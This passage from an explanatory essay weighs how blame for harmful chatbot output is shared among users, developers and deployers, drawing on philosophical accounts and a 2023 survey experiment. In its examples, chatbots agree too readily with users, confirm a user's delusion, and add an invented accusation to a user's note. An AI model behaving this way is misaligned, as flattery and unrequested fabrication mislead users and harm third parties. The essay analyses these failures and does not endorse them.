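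A company that has measured a failure and done everything reasonable to prevent it may be blameless for the few cases that remain. Those cases are the best candidates for the gap that Königs asks about. What counts as reasonable also changes as evidence comes in. A company could once have claimed that it did not foresee how safeguards might fail over hundreds of messages, but OpenAI could hardly claim that after August 2025, when it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

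Königs mentions that some philosophers don't think negligence deserves blame, because a negligent person fails to think of the danger. That defence wouldn't help a company that had measured the danger, and if it went ahead without reasonable precautions, it would be reckless, which is worse than being negligent. He also separates blame from moral liability, meaning a duty to compensate someone for damage. A careful company might therefore owe the neighbours a correction and some money without deserving blame.

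### Why the user may deserve more blame than credit

Porsdam Mann and colleagues focus more on the user and argue that blame and credit have different requirements. A person can deserve blame for a bad result through carelessness alone, but to deserve credit for a good one they must put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice. A chatbot reduces the effort but not the duty to be careful, so users can deserve full blame for bad text and little credit for good text.

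A user who types one line and gets back the civil note in reply A can't take much credit for its tact. But a user who gets reply C and posts it without reading it properly is to blame for spreading the accusation, even though the effort was the same and the chatbot supplied the words. The company still bears some responsibility, because Porsdam Mann and colleagues also want developers to warn people about inaccurate output and improve their content moderation.

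The argument depends on the user having been able to check the text. Suppose the user doesn't read German and asks for the noise complaint in German, and the chatbot adds the accusation in translation. The user couldn't have noticed it without asking someone else to read the note. Under Lepora and Goodin's test, "should have known" covers only what a person could have found out. It might be reasonable to expect the user to ask a German speaker before making a formal complaint to a landlord, but less so before putting a note through a door.

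A user can put a lot of work into a chatbot's text by rejecting drafts, supplying facts and rewriting paragraphs. Porsdam Mann and colleagues tie credit to effort and skill, not to whether a person used AI, so their view allows this user to deserve credit. The asymmetry between credit and blame is therefore largest for a one-line request and shrinks as the user does more.

The argument also concerns people who use generated text in ways that affect others. It hardly applies to a user whom the text itself harms, such as someone whose delusion a chatbot confirmed. Carelessness towards oneself is different from carelessness towards others, and a person with a delusion may not have been capable of taking such care.

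### How people assign credit and blame

Several of the same researchers tested whether the public agrees. For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment between July and September 2023, with 1,802 participants in the final samples from Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who quickly skimmed a blog post and published it. Robin had written the post without a language model, generated it with a standard one, or generated it with one fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

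The table shows differences in the average ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant one.

| Country | Participants | Credit: standard model compared with no model | Credit: personalised model compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 448 | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* |
| United States | 463 | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 |
| China | 603 | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 |
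| Singapore | 288 | No data | +17.6* | No data |

Participants gave Robin less credit for work done with a standard model in all three countries with a usable comparison group (a programming error spoiled Singapore's). Using the model didn't significantly reduce blame in any of them, and British participants blamed Robin more when AI was used. This fits the asymmetry well. A non-significant result doesn't prove that blame was unchanged, but the uncertainty is fairly small. In China, where average blame fell slightly, the data are compatible with a drop of up to about seven points.

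Training the model on Robin's own writing restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States. That supports the idea that people give credit for past effort as well as current work. The training made no significant difference to blame except in China, where Robin got about five points more blame for using the personalised model. That difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to technology.

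Earp and colleagues also found that Robin got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one in every condition and country. They treat this cautiously, since a point of blame may not equal a point of credit. The results describe people who understood the set-up. The researchers excluded 30% of the initial British participants, mostly for failing a comprehension check.

Participants rated only Robin, which is the main limitation for understanding how people divide responsibility. A high rating might mean that they thought the company innocent, or that nobody had asked them about it. Ratings of blame also needn't add up to 100, since two people who commit a robbery together can each be fully to blame. To learn how people divide blame, researchers would have to ask about the user, the model's developer and the company running the app in the same story. The delegation experiments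 don't answer this either, because they measured how people and machines behaved, not whom anyone blamed.

The story also leaves out whether Robin asked for the disinformation, and mentions only that Robin entered some short prompts. For the note to the neighbours, it matters a great deal whether the user requested the accusation. People's judgements might change if the researchers told them whether Robin had asked for the disinformation.

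### How the accounts divide responsibility

The developer trains the model. The deployer builds a product on it, writes the product's instructions and usually keeps the logs. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, while a firm that builds a comedy app on OpenAI's model is only a deployer. The table shows how each account applies to the developer, the deployer and the user. "Co-authorship" here means that the user has read a note containing the invented accusation and posted it.

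| Account | Echoing | Unrequested elaboration | Co-authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goffman | The user for an insult in a note they send; the deployer, or nobody, for agreement in the chat | Nobody, until the user adopts the draft | The user, by sending it in their own name |
| Kutz | Staff at either company who knowingly worked on rewarding agreement | Staff who had reason to expect invented claims | The user for posting it; staff for their part in the product |
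| Lepora and Goodin | The user mainly; both companies if the agreement encouraged a wrong | Both companies, if they could and should have known | The user mainly; the companies for supplying an essential part |
| Matthias | Nobody for the individual reply | Nobody for the individual reply | The user for choosing to post it |
| Königs | Whichever company was careless | Whichever company was careless | The user, and any careless company |
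| Porsdam Mann and colleagues | The user, if careless in passing it on | The user, if careless in passing it on; the developer also has duties to prevent it | The user, with little credit for any good writing in the note |

The accounts agree most about a user who reads the accusation and posts it. Under all of them, that user bears some responsibility, and under several, the companies do too. They disagree most about an accusation that the user hasn't read or sent. Under Matthias's argument, nobody is to blame for it, whereas Königs would look for carelessness at the companies. Königs's view is stronger for failures that the companies have already seen many times. Nobody asked for the accusation, so it is hard to find anyone else to share the blame, which is also a good reason for Anthropic's higher standard for uninstructed output.

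Lepora and Goodin's factors separate a developer's responsibility from a deployer's fairly well, though none of the accounts was designed to do so. If a model agrees with users too readily in every product, the developer made the larger contribution and is the one that can retrain it. If the deployer of a companion app instructs an otherwise balanced model to support whatever the user says, that instruction is the essential contribution. The deployer is also more likely to know that its users are teenagers or lonely, and this knowledge increases its share of the blame.

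Some products have another contributor. On Character.AI, users write the descriptions of characters that other people talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the site, notes that researchers know little about how character creators see their own responsibility. Goffman defines an author as someone who chooses both the sentiments and the words. The creator of a jealous boyfriend character chooses only the sentiment, and the model later generates the words in a conversation the creator will never read.
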